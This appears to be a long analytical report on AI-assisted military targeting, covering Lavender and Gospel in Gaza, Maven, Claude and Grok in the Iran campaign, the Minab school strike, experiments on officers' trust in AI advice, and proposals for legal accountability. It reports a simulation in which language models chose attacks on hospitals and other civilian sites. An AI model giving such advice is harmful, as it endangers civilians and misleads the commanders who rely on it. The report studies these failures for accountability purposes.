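Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed them for an article that the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. All six spoke anonymously, and all had served in the Gaza war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants at its peak, and that the number changed with the score the army set as its threshold.

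By their account, Lavender was partly vetted. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were linked to militant groups. The army then approved the list for wide use. A sample of that size gives a fairly precise figure, but only for the list as it stood that day. If the 90% held for all 37,000 names, some 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The error rate was probably higher whenever commanders lowered the threshold to get more names. One officer said the developers had trained the system partly on data about employees of Gaza's Hamas-run security ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. Even a correct name could lead to the wrong person, because militants sometimes passed their phones to relatives or strangers.

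One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and added nothing except a stamp of approval. At that pace a single officer could clear all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Officers also said that after the sample check their superiors expected them to treat Lavender's output much like an order, with no need to look at the raw intelligence behind it. An instruction like that shifts much of the blame to superiors, as it did for the Patriot crews.

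The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes that might kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant Lavender had marked. This claim has better support than the one about 20-second reviews. In December 2024 the New York Times reported, from its own sources, that an order issued on the war's first day let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed.

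The military rejected the rest. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each proposed target independently. In its account, software informs the analysts and a commander decides whether to strike. Much of this could be true even if the officers' accounts are accurate. A database can produce a ranked list, and an officer can spend 20 seconds on a target and still comply, on paper, with a rule requiring independent examination. The dispute is mainly about what happened in practice, and neither a policy statement nor six people's accounts can establish that for the whole army.

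There is more on-the-record evidence about Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. The military's website described the goal as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A match would be reassuring if the two judgements were independent, but staff could also learn to treat disagreement as a fault.

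Nobody is publicly known to have been punished for approving a target from either system. The Israeli military did act quickly after its drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in April 2024, dismissing two officers within days and reprimanding others. In that case the victims included foreigners, their employer had told the army about the convoy, and the mistake was obvious. If Lavender wrongly marked a man as a militant and he was killed, the military would probably count him as a militant in its figures, and nobody would open an inquiry.

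### Maven, Claude and Grok in the Iran campaign

American officials have been far more open about using AI against Iran, at least in general terms. The main system is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that grew out of Project Maven. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to find the most important targets and to help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using several advanced AI tools.

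O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. According to Just Security, the first day's total was ten times what staffs could process before Maven.

A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, but the time spent on each depended on how many teams were working, which is not public. Fifty teams working around the clock would have had 72 minutes per target, and five would have had about seven. Planners had also prepared many of the targets before the war, so much of the checking, good or bad, must have happened months or years earlier. The 86-second average is more relevant to the people who had to give final approval, especially if there were few of them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor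 that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the files. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Accounts differ on what Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a New York Times story, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, states that Claude works with Maven but does not directly create targets. If Claude only summarised a list that other software had made, the main danger was that it would drop a caveat. If it chose the targets, a commander needed to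 know how often it chose wrongly. Anthropic has said it had not validated Claude for choosing targets. The company's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms does not show whether the model was accurate.

The best evidence on Grok is a sworn declaration that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer submitted in June 2026 in a lawsuit against xAI, the company behind Grok. According to Just Security, the officer credited the government version of Grok with contributing to Maven workflows that sent "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". The lawsuit was about turbines that power an xAI data centre, according to Pakistan Today's *US says Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026).

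A senior official who lies under oath risks prosecution, so it is safe to conclude that Grok was part of the process. But the government was supporting xAI in the case, as *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) points out, and making Grok sound indispensable helped that side. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from formatting an order to choosing which building to strike. The statement also doesn't indicate how anyone had tested Grok for the work.

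US forces used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson cited in Just Security. The Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, after the war had begun. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy in Focus, explains that this gives the platform long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. The designation is a budget decision and gives commanders no evidence that Maven is reliable. Years of use would be good evidence if someone had recorded how often Maven was right, but the Pentagon has published no such figures for Iran.

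### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The school had once been inside the base. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall between the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and posted on social media.

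On the morning of 28 February, as the war began, staff told the pupils that school was closing and started telephoning parents. Many parents later said they had half an hour or less before the first missile hit, at around 11.20. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, quotes a Red Crescent doctor as saying the principal then moved some of the children to the prayer room. The second missile hit that part of the building. Some accounts mention a third missile.

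Estimates of the death toll changed for months. On the first day the Iranian state broadcaster reported 40 dead, and the local governor then announced that 51 pupils had died. The next day the education ministry reported 149 dead pupils, and state media soon settled on 168 people. American reports have given figures from 165 to about 180. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official count to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars has matched names to at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached the same two figures.

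The lists of names are the most trustworthy source for the toll. Iran's government had an interest in a high number, but its prosecutor cut the official toll by 12, and independent researchers then identified roughly as many people by name as he had counted. The remaining uncertainty is small and does not affect any question of blame.

The American failure began long before the war. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its replacement is years late, and a US government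 watchdog reported long-standing problems in 2020.

When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are out of date, officers are supposed to verify the target with newer images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to the New York Times story in the Oman Observer. That check should have caught an old entry, but the Times also reported that the images planners used were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the wall had been up for at least three years, so even these images may have shown that the school was separate from the base. An analyst looking at the site that same year did notice a change.

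The other safeguard was optional vetting of the target by intelligence agencies. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. But the rule lets a commander skip vetting, so skipping it would probably not by itself breach procedure. Whether it would breach the legal duty to verify the target is a separate question.

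In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026) reported that three sources had told CNN that the platform used to develop targets displayed repeated warnings that the intelligence was old and needed checking, and that senior officials bypassed them for "expediency". If this is true, the software's advice was good and officials ignored it.

The preliminary inquiry that pointed to American forces took less than two weeks. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report in March that the formal investigation would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who fired the missiles. Little has come out officially since then:

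- A general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry and submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress. KEYT, which carried CNN's story, reported that Central Command had held on to it since.
- On 19 May Admiral Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", as Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) records.
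- In June senators tried to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). More demands from lawmakers followed in July.
- In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by the 26th of that month. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November.
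- On 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school was hit, so doubt about that cannot explain the delay. No reprimand or dismissal over the strike has become public. The Pentagon may have taken measures in private, but nine months on, neither the families nor Congress can tell whether it has.

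The only published official findings come from the UN mission, whose members are independent experts. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or from the strikes on the base next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

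That finding excludes a technical failure of the missile, but it is weaker evidence of the planners' state of mind, because a planner who believed the building belonged to the navy would have aimed at the same spot. According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, the mission could not question the planners and had written to Washington three times without a reply.

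### Whether AI caused the strike

People blamed AI within days of the school strike in Iran. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and described the strike as a common human error in war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, heard the same from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, complained that the public was arguing about Claude's personality while the targeting ran on Maven.

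By October, the reported account of the strike had changed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the school, still on record as an IRGC facility, as one of the sites for the first day. Some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent such accidents, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut it back sharply.

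None of these explanations excludes the others, and most of the evidence that would test them is in military files.

| Explanation | Evidence that would test it | Who would have most to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the database | The 2019 note and the history of later reviews | The agency that maintains the entries, and planners who did not check this one |
| Officers bypassed warnings about old data | A log of each warning and of who dismissed it | The officers who went ahead |
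| Staff trusted Maven too much | Time spent on the file, and any questions raised about it | The staff, and whoever set the pace or told them to rely on the list |
| Civilian-harm specialists were absent | Staffing records and the specialists' instructions | Whoever cut the team |

The strike would almost certainly not have happened if the database entry had been correct, whatever software the staff used. Without Maven, the building would still have been on file as a naval facility, and a staff working by hand might well have bombed it. A similar error happened without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. This happened because the CIA had marked a Yugoslav arms agency in the wrong place on the map, and the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address. The CIA later dismissed one officer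 and reprimanded six others.

The strongest argument against Maven is that it cut the time needed to produce a target list from hours to minutes, which may have removed the chance for someone to open the folder, wonder about the wall and look for a newer picture. Nobody can prove that a slower staff would have done so, and several earlier reviews of this building missed the change even though they were not rushed. On present evidence, the database therefore looks like the main cause. Maven probably made it less likely that anyone would catch the error, though that judgement could change if the Pentagon releases its report.

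For a commander's legal position, the reported warnings matter more than whether this was an AI failure, since a court can infer doubt from a dismissed warning. The inference would be easier to draw if the notice was rare, because it would then have been close to a direct warning about this file. If it appeared on half the files in the system, staff had probably stopped noticing it, and the failure lies partly with those who let the data go out of date. The published accounts do not include how common the notice was, and it is not certain that Maven was the platform that displayed it.

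David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike. That is very likely true, and Bloomberg did not report otherwise, but it does little to show which of these explanations is right, because a person approved the strike in all of them. Jack Shanahan, who once led Project Maven, addressed the legal issue more directly when he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

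### What leaks and sworn statements can establish

Leaks are quite good evidence that something exists. Several newspapers with different sources agree that the Minab entry was out of date, and it would be surprising if they were all wrong. Procedures are also easy to confirm from leaks, since hundreds of people may have followed them. It is much harder to establish how often something happened. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name knows what he did, but he can only guess at what happened on other shifts. It is harder still to establish what a commander believed when approving a strike, although most prosecutions would depend on it.

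The sources have conflicting interests. In March, the month the Pentagon gave Maven permanent status, officials told reporters that AI was not to blame. Central Command staff benefit if the blame falls on another agency's database, and that agency's staff benefit if it falls on commanders who skipped the checks. The Israeli officers may have wanted to ease their consciences or change a policy they disliked. These motives don't show that anyone lied, but an account is more credible when it hurts the person giving it, as with the officer who called himself a rubber stamp, and agreement between people with opposing interests is stronger evidence than agreement between colleagues.

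Mistakes are also more likely to become public than successes. If Maven flagged a clinic and a planner removed it from the target list, the press probably never heard about it. The known cases therefore can't show whether AI advice makes mistaken strikes more or less common. Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question in *Maven's dawn*, using casualty records from Somalia, where US forces used an early version of Maven. Civilian harm rose after the AI arrived, and he found no evidence that it had reduced harm. That weakens the claim that such tools protect civilians, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and the number of strikes grew.

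Only the armed forces can supply the missing figures, by reviewing each strike and recording whether the target was what the software and staff had said it was. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". According to Just Security, the Trump administration has significantly cut the resources for those checks.

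## Experiments on officers' trust in AI advice and on the tools' errors

Controlled experiments can provide some of the figures missing from leaks and official statements. Researchers who write the advice themselves know whether it is right, and can give the same wrong advice to hundreds of people and count how many accept it. But the participants are not exhausted, under fire or about to kill anyone.

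Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable. Legal writing on targeting mostly concerns automation bias, but algorithm aversion can also lead to civilian deaths if an officer dismisses a correct warning.

### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

The largest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a 2022 survey experiment that gave an aircraft identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. People who knew least about AI slightly distrusted its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions on AI correctly, so the survey included few experts, and it took place before most people had used a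 chatbot.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

Participants judged from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They also described the adviser as either extensively tested for the task or "still undergoing testing",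 which is close to being unvetted.

The researchers counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to get the answer right. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. The rounds counted appear to include some in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By both measures, cadets were misled about half as often as the public.

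The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to trust. Cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But they counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what 236 people would produce if every easy round with AI advice were included, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to switch to. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

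Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested as when told that its testing was incomplete (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. The matched public sample showed no significant difference on either point. A commander who relied on a tool despite knowing that its testing was incomplete could hardly argue that no trained officer would have recognized that this mattered. But the cadets knew about the testing only because the information was on their screen, and a briefing slide drafted with a chatbot may not include it.

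It is not clear why the cadets did better. West Point teaches its students about AI, and they scored higher on AI knowledge, but neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who made mistakes. The cadets may also have been better at the task. During practice they got 77% of the aircraft right, while the public got 52%, about the same as guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. They think military education probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

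### Approving strikes and opening fire

Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler studied a decision closer to a commander's than identifying aircraft, which is a junior operator's job, in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

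The experiment compared trust in the software with trust in human officers, and people can trust human officers too much, as Colonel Klein may have done at Kunduz. Participants could therefore have trusted the software less than a person and still trusted it too much.

When participants were given more detail about the intelligence, they became as willing to approve a strike on the software's information as on an officer's. The abstract describes this as a success for explainable AI, meaning systems that show users the grounds for their output, and reports that it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But the change is an improvement only if the details are true and relevant, and a chatbot can supply convincing details that are neither. It is sensible for a commander to ask for reasons, but the commander still needs some way to check them.

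These results seem to conflict with the Israeli officers' accounts of approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds, but both could be accurate. The officers said they had a queue of targets and a superior who expected the list to go through, and participants in an experiment have neither. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute the result to decisions higher up, not to the operator's bias, if procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

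Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each trainee watched 12 short videos of a stranger near friendly soldiers and decided whether to fire a remote-controlled weapon. Some videos had labels imitating those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were false. Neither true nor false labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

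In one set of videos, the cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, so some of them shot a person with a camera. Correct labels could have prevented those errors, but there is no sign that they did. The instructions had warned that labels might be wrong, so the cadets may have ignored them all. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, limit the finding to fairly simple situations where people feel confident about what they see.

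### Advice that nobody can check on the spot

A commander reading a ranked list of houses usually has no picture that would show whether the list is right. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) created similar uncertainty in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 people saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

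When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answers 58.3% of the time. In those rounds their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing. The robot's general warning that it could be wrong did not protect them. Participants who reversed their answers had initially rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

Deferring to the robot wasn't necessarily foolish, since the participants doubted their own memories and had no evidence on whether the robot's was better. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to model real military target identification, but the participants' position resembles that of a commander with an unvetted tool.

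*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a question with no correct answer. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a robot or a human assistant. They then considered an imaginary war in which saving soldiers meant sacrificing civilians, and chose between five options. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians and saved all the soldiers. Thirty cadets changed their answers, 49% of those with the robot and 48% of those with the human. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 changed again.

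Some of this may have been second thoughts, which the experiment could not rule out because it had no group that answered repeatedly without advice. The result is still relevant to proportionality, which is also a matter of judgement. The robot was no more persuasive than the human, so the result does not support a special rule for machines. But it suggests that a commander who hears only one recommendation on such a question may adopt the adviser's values without noticing.

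| Experiment | Participants | Whether they could check the advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | Yes, from the picture | Followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Yes, from the video | Labels made no significant difference |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | To some extent, with extra detail | Approved fewer strikes on software's information than on officers' |
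| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 people | No, only from memory | Reversed 58% of answers when the robot disagreed |
| Tossell and colleagues | 62 US cadets | No correct answer existed | About half changed their answer, for robot and human alike |

The table suggests that people resist wrong advice when they can see it is wrong and often follow it when they can't. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, but the pattern fits Holbrook and colleagues' finding that the least confident participants were the most likely to change their minds.

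### How often the tools are wrong

Whether officers trust a tool too much depends on how accurate it is, and there is little public evidence on that. The best-known figure is from a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven correctly identified about 60% of tanks, while soldiers identified 84%. The software has changed since then, and no comparable figure for the current version is public. Even a current percentage of tanks found would not show how many of the tool's flags were false.

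A tool that does worse than people can still be useful. If Maven's misses had been independent of the soldiers' misses, at least one of them would have found about 94% of the tanks. Together they would also have produced more false alarms than either alone, and the gain would shrink if both tended to miss the same camouflaged vehicles.

More recent public claims about Maven mostly concern speed. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. That comparison doesn't include an error rate. Commanders were using poorly tested models long before chatbots. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that hardly anyone has adequately validated the tactical and operational models that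 commanders use, apart from those based on physics. An armed force that required validation only for AI tools would overlook the same problem in its older models.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) measured how often language models chose legally doubtful targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and attacks on military sites, on five "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, and on five civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

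| Model | Crises with at least one attack on a civilian site | Attacks on civilian sites per crisis | Attacks on dual-use sites per crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The alarming share of crises with an attack on civilians depends on how many choices each crisis involved. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns could make 252 choices, so even Llama attacked a civilian site in only about 1.4% of them. Choosing actions at random would have produced 42 such attacks per crisis. The rate per choice is more relevant to a headquarters that asks for one recommendation, while one that relies on a model for weeks has more reason to look at the share of crises.

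Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian site a rough death toll based on past attacks. The average estimated toll per strike on these sites rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Testing a chatbot with one question might therefore not reveal the worst advice it would give a staff over a long crisis. The models also differed, although with 30 crises each, the difference between Gemini and GPT-4o could be due to chance. On a platform that offers several models, such as GenAI.mil, the choice of model may affect how much unlawful advice a staff receives.

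The experiment has serious limits. Half of the available actions were attacks, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression, and no human players faced the same choices. All three models are now out of date, so the rates should not be applied to the models that staffs use today. The models played governments rather than advising officers, and the list of actions labelled a hospital as a hospital. A commander who followed advice to bomb a labelled hospital could not claim to have mistaken it for something else. Advice that describes a hospital as a barracks is more dangerous, and the experiment did not test for it.

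Drinkall notes that other researchers test whether models refuse plainly unlawful orders. Such refusals are a useful minimum, but they don't cover strikes on dual-use targets, which made up most of the legally doubtful choices. Whether these strikes are lawful depends on facts about each bridge or power station that a model may not have.

### Whom people blame

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked people to rate the responsibility of human drivers and their cars' warning systems. Participants assigned some responsibility to systems that used AI but none to ordinary mechanical ones, even though both only gave warnings. If judges and court-martial panels bring similar intuitions to cases involving AI advice, some may shift part of the blame from a commander to the software. The study was about driving, however, and does not establish how military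 officers would judge a colleague.

In the vignette used in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a general sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but its pilot, either a human or an AI system, kills a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The study analyzed answers from 307 people recruited online in the United States, Japan and Germany. The general delegated the attack and did not act on advice, so people's views of him are a poor guide to how they would judge a commander misled by an AI tool.

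Earlier research summarised by Kahn and colleagues found that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act. A commander who bombs a house on bad advice may therefore attract more blame than one who rejects good advice and lets a rocket crew escape, even if the rockets kill as many people. This tendency partly matches the law of armed conflict, which, as Shereshevsky points out, permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them. A commander who distrusts a target nomination can therefore usually decline it without breaking that law.

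Sharing blame with a machine may also change how officers behave. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people let a machine decide partly to protect themselves from guilt. The cadets they studied did not show this, but they were making simple decisions about what they could see for themselves. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a study of AI-assisted legal decisions, emphasises that public opinion does not determine legal liability. Public opinion is more likely to influence whether prosecutors bring a charge and whether a superior removes an officer from command.

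### From cadets to commanders

The West Point participants were about 22 years old, had never commanded a battalion and spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey. They judged one aircraft at a time, with no superior waiting for an answer. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that time pressure makes automation bias more likely, so a tired staff in a real war might do worse. Knowing that real people would die might make officers more careful, although the Lavender accounts give little reason to expect this.

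In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed people closer to command, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He measured their attitudes to AI, not whether they followed wrong advice, and people often report more caution than they show under pressure. According to Kahn and colleagues, his work has found officers and cadets who trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use.

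Short experiments also cannot show how trust builds over time. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. A tool that has been right for six months may therefore deserve trust and still be especially dangerous when it is wrong. Participants in these experiments also knew when advice came from a machine, whereas a commander may not know.

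### If most officers would have deferred

If a future experiment found that 80% of serving officers would have accepted the same wrong target from the same tool, the defence would argue that the accused's decision was reasonable. But a reasonable commander can be more careful than the average one, so a common mistake may still be a failure of care. The result would, however, be a good reason to change the conditions in which officers use the tool.

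The example suggests that courts could use such evidence to excuse the individual, because punishing someone for an error that nearly every trained colleague would have made is unfair and unlikely to prevent the next one. They could also use it against whoever relied on that individual as a safeguard. A check that 80% of officers fail does not catch many mistakes, and an armed force that calls human approval a precaution has to show that the approval catches them.

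The existing results suggest that how far someone can be blamed for following wrong advice depends on the kind of decision. When the evidence against the advice was on the screen, the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than one time in ten. An officer who followed wrong advice despite a clear and current picture of a playground would struggle to call that a normal error, although an honest mistake would still be a defence to most war crimes. The participants in the memory experiment had nothing to check the advice against, and most of them accepted it. An operator in that position would be harder to blame, but the operator's approval would add almost nothing to the tool's recommendation.

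Operators can fairly argue in their defence that the law cannot demand more scepticism than trained people have. But a headquarters can take precautions that don't require unusual scepticism, such as obtaining a second source, giving operators fewer targets an hour or postponing the strike. Wolf observes that legal debate about verification with AI has concentrated on the operators, especially how much time they have, what they know and how biased they are. The experiments are a reason to examine the officers who design the process as well. A colonel who has read that most operators accept whatever a tool proposes cannot reasonably treat their approval as verification, even if each operator did what almost anyone would have done.

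## Proposals to close the accountability gaps

Convicting the officer who accepted a tool's bad advice may not prevent the next mistake, so reformers tend to focus instead on the superior who allowed the tool into the headquarters or the company that sold it. Some would make the state pay regardless of fault. Others would leave liability rules unchanged and change how headquarters work, as would most of the legislation now before the US Congress.

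### Software as a "digital subordinate"

Scharf and Bazzy, of Case Western Reserve University, propose that courts treat an AI targeting system as a "digital subordinate". Its commander would have to prepare and supervise it much as a commander trains and supervises soldiers, and would face punishment for failing to. In their example, a system flags a building in a busy neighbourhood as a weapons store because of its size, heat and activity. Missiles hit the building within minutes, and it turns out to be a shelter for displaced families. Because nobody meant to kill the families, ordinary war crimes law offers little basis for holding anyone accountable. Scharf and Bazzy think judges can close this gap by adapting command responsibility, without new treaty rules.

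One proposal is to treat the commander as the AI tool's superior, because a military commander can be convicted under Article 28 of the Rome Statute if they "should have known" about subordinates' crimes, whereas a direct perpetrator must have acted with intent and knowledge. Suppose a tool has mislabelled two schools in a month, and a colonel who never reads the error reports approves a strike on a third. The colonel can plead an honest mistake as the person who approved the strike, but as the tool's superior, the colonel should have known about the errors and could have stopped using it.

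Extending command responsibility to software is difficult because the doctrine requires a crime by the subordinate, and software has no intent. A court could ask whether the software's choice would have been criminal if a person had made it knowingly, but that assumes the guilty intent that is missing. It would also treat two colonels differently for the same mistake. One who believed a careless analyst would go free, because the analyst was honestly wrong, while one who believed software that made the same error could go to prison. A defender of this test could answer that the service can discipline the analyst but not the program, so somebody has to bear the program's share of the responsibility. That is a good reason to supervise software more closely than people, but a weaker reason to call the result a war crime.

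Article 22 of the Rome Statute would be a further obstacle at the International Criminal Court, because it forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the accused. A prosecutor could reply that the article covers only the definitions of crimes, and that command responsibility is a way of taking part in one. That argument might succeed, but a national parliament that supports the proposal would do better to enact it than to rely on judges.

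Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders. This stretches effective control a long way, and it makes sense for only some of these people. An operator can stop a strike, and an engineer with the power to withdraw a faulty update sometimes can too, but a procurement officer who signed the contract three years earlier cannot.

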